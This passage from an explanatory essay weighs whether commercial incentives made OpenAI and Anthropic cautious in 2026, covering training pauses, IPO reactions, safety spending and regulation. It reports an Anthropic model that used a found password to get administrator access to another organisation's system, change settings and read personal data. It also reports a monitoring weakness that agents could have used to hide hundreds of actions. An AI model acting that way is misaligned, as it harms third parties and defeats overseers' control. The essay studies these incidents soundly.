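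The hypothesis would not predict these pauses from OpenAI, the company with the weaker finances. OpenAI may still have expected large future profits and wanted to protect them. Or it may have been under so much scrutiny by September that even a company with no long-term plans would have been foolish to release an unreliable model. The pauses also came after its agents had already reached outside systems, so they don't show that OpenAI was careful beforehand, just as a bank that tightens its lending standards after its loans go bad has not shown that it made those loans carefully.

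OpenAI also resumed training before anyone outside had confirmed that its repairs worked. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had reviewed OpenAI's internal system and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents.

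Anthropic had similar trouble. Its prospectus describes four models that reached real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. Someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that in one case an early version of a model, given an impossible task, found a stored password and used it to gain administrator access to another organisation's system. The model then changed settings and accessed an individual's personal data. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected and found no sign that the models were trying to evade human oversight. It suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier parts of its training.

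Anthropic also delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month, in this case to better protect the model's trained parameters from theft. Theft could endanger the public, but theft by a rival would also cost Anthropic much of what it had spent on the model, which was enough to justify the delay on commercial grounds alone. The charter value argument predicts this kind of caution, but only where the owners bear enough of the loss themselves. The delay is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic would wait as long to prevent a harm that fell mostly on other people.

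All these pauses were short, but they still set the companies back. OpenAI's two pauses totaled 25 days, about a fifth of the four-month gap between closed and open-weight models, and Anthropic's delay took up more than a quarter of that gap. The companies lost less of their lead than that, because each stopped only some of its work and rivals were pausing too. Anthropic still warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

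### Did investors punish the incidents?

If an accident can destroy a developer's future profits, investors should value its shares less when its models break into other people's systems. Anthropic described such incidents in October, along with about 94 pages of other risks. Three weeks later it sold its shares above its initial range of $70 to $78, and they rose 17 percent on the first day.

This suggests that investors expected such incidents to cost the company little. They may have been right, since nobody had reported serious harm and some of the incidents were already public. But their reaction provides almost no information about a much worse accident, the kind that the race models cover. As Mowshowitz points out, investors can't usefully price a catastrophe into the company's shares or bonds if it would also destroy the rest of their portfolios. A coalition of advocacy groups is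 suing Anthropic and other developers, claiming that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. If the courts agreed, incidents could become much more expensive for shareholders.

On the day the shares began trading, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the charter value argument in his own words. He said that the company's improved financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing" and promised to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. This is a much firmer promise than the February policy. The prospectus is less reassuring. Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic does not intend to slow frontier development on its own, and that its business plan depends on using AI to automate its research. Anthropic tells investors that it would otherwise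 lose to its rivals. It also warns them that this automation may improve its models faster than it can develop safeguards for them.

### How much do they spend on safety?

The most direct test would compare each company's safety spending with its revenue over several years, but the available figures are too crude for that. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Even if that flight carried 300 people who all worked at Anthropic, they would be about 6 percent of the 5,300 staff the company had by September. Olson's estimate depends on who counts as working on safety, since an engineer who hardens a test environment may have no safety title.

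*how much of ai labs research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measures publications instead. It uses a language model to judge from the title how likely each piece of a company's research is to concern safety. This can show whether safety makes up a growing share of what a company publishes, but companies have good commercial reasons to publish their safety research and keep their methods for building better models secret. A rising share could therefore mean more secrecy rather than more safety work. The post also warns that Google DeepMind's share is not comparable with the others, because it comes from an index of papers and theirs come from company websites.

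Neither source shows whether safety spending rose as fast as revenue. At Anthropic, safety spending would have had to grow about twelvefold from 2024 to 2025 to remain the same share of revenue.

### Which rules do the incumbents want?

Existing banks have usually wanted entry limits to stay, while leading AI developers have so far mostly supported rules that apply to themselves. Anthropic endorsed California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026 and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Illinois has used the same threshold. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September.

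A revenue threshold burdens a company only after it has grown, unlike the old minimum capital for national banks, which a founder had to pay before opening. Anthropic would have been below the $500 million line on its 2024 revenue and far above it on its 2025 revenue. A company just over the line bears a heavier burden relative to its revenue than a giant does. If complying cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in sales, but about 0.03 percent for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate. The threshold therefore protects incumbents slightly from medium-sized rivals, but not from new ones.

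The main weakness of a revenue threshold is that revenue is a poor guide to danger. A developer that gives its models away may earn little from them, and so escape the heaviest duties even if its models are only four months behind the best. Lowering the threshold would cover it but also raise the cost of starting a company.

Amodei went further in an essay of 12 September, urging the whole industry to slow down. He argued that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger. Critics of the large developers suspect that such proposals protect the companies that make them, and a common pace would help the leading company, arguably Anthropic at the time, to stay ahead. But it would also restrain Anthropic, and it would secure the leaders' profits only if it also bound open-weight developers, who would otherwise use the delay to catch up.

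The other companies have not agreed to slow down together. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the general idea of pacing, but Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, as ETV Bharat reported. Letting outside evaluators work inside the company is the only part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic has committed to without waiting for other companies. Mowshowitz, who wants developers to do more about the risk of catastrophe, thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and what the company would give up to avoid it.
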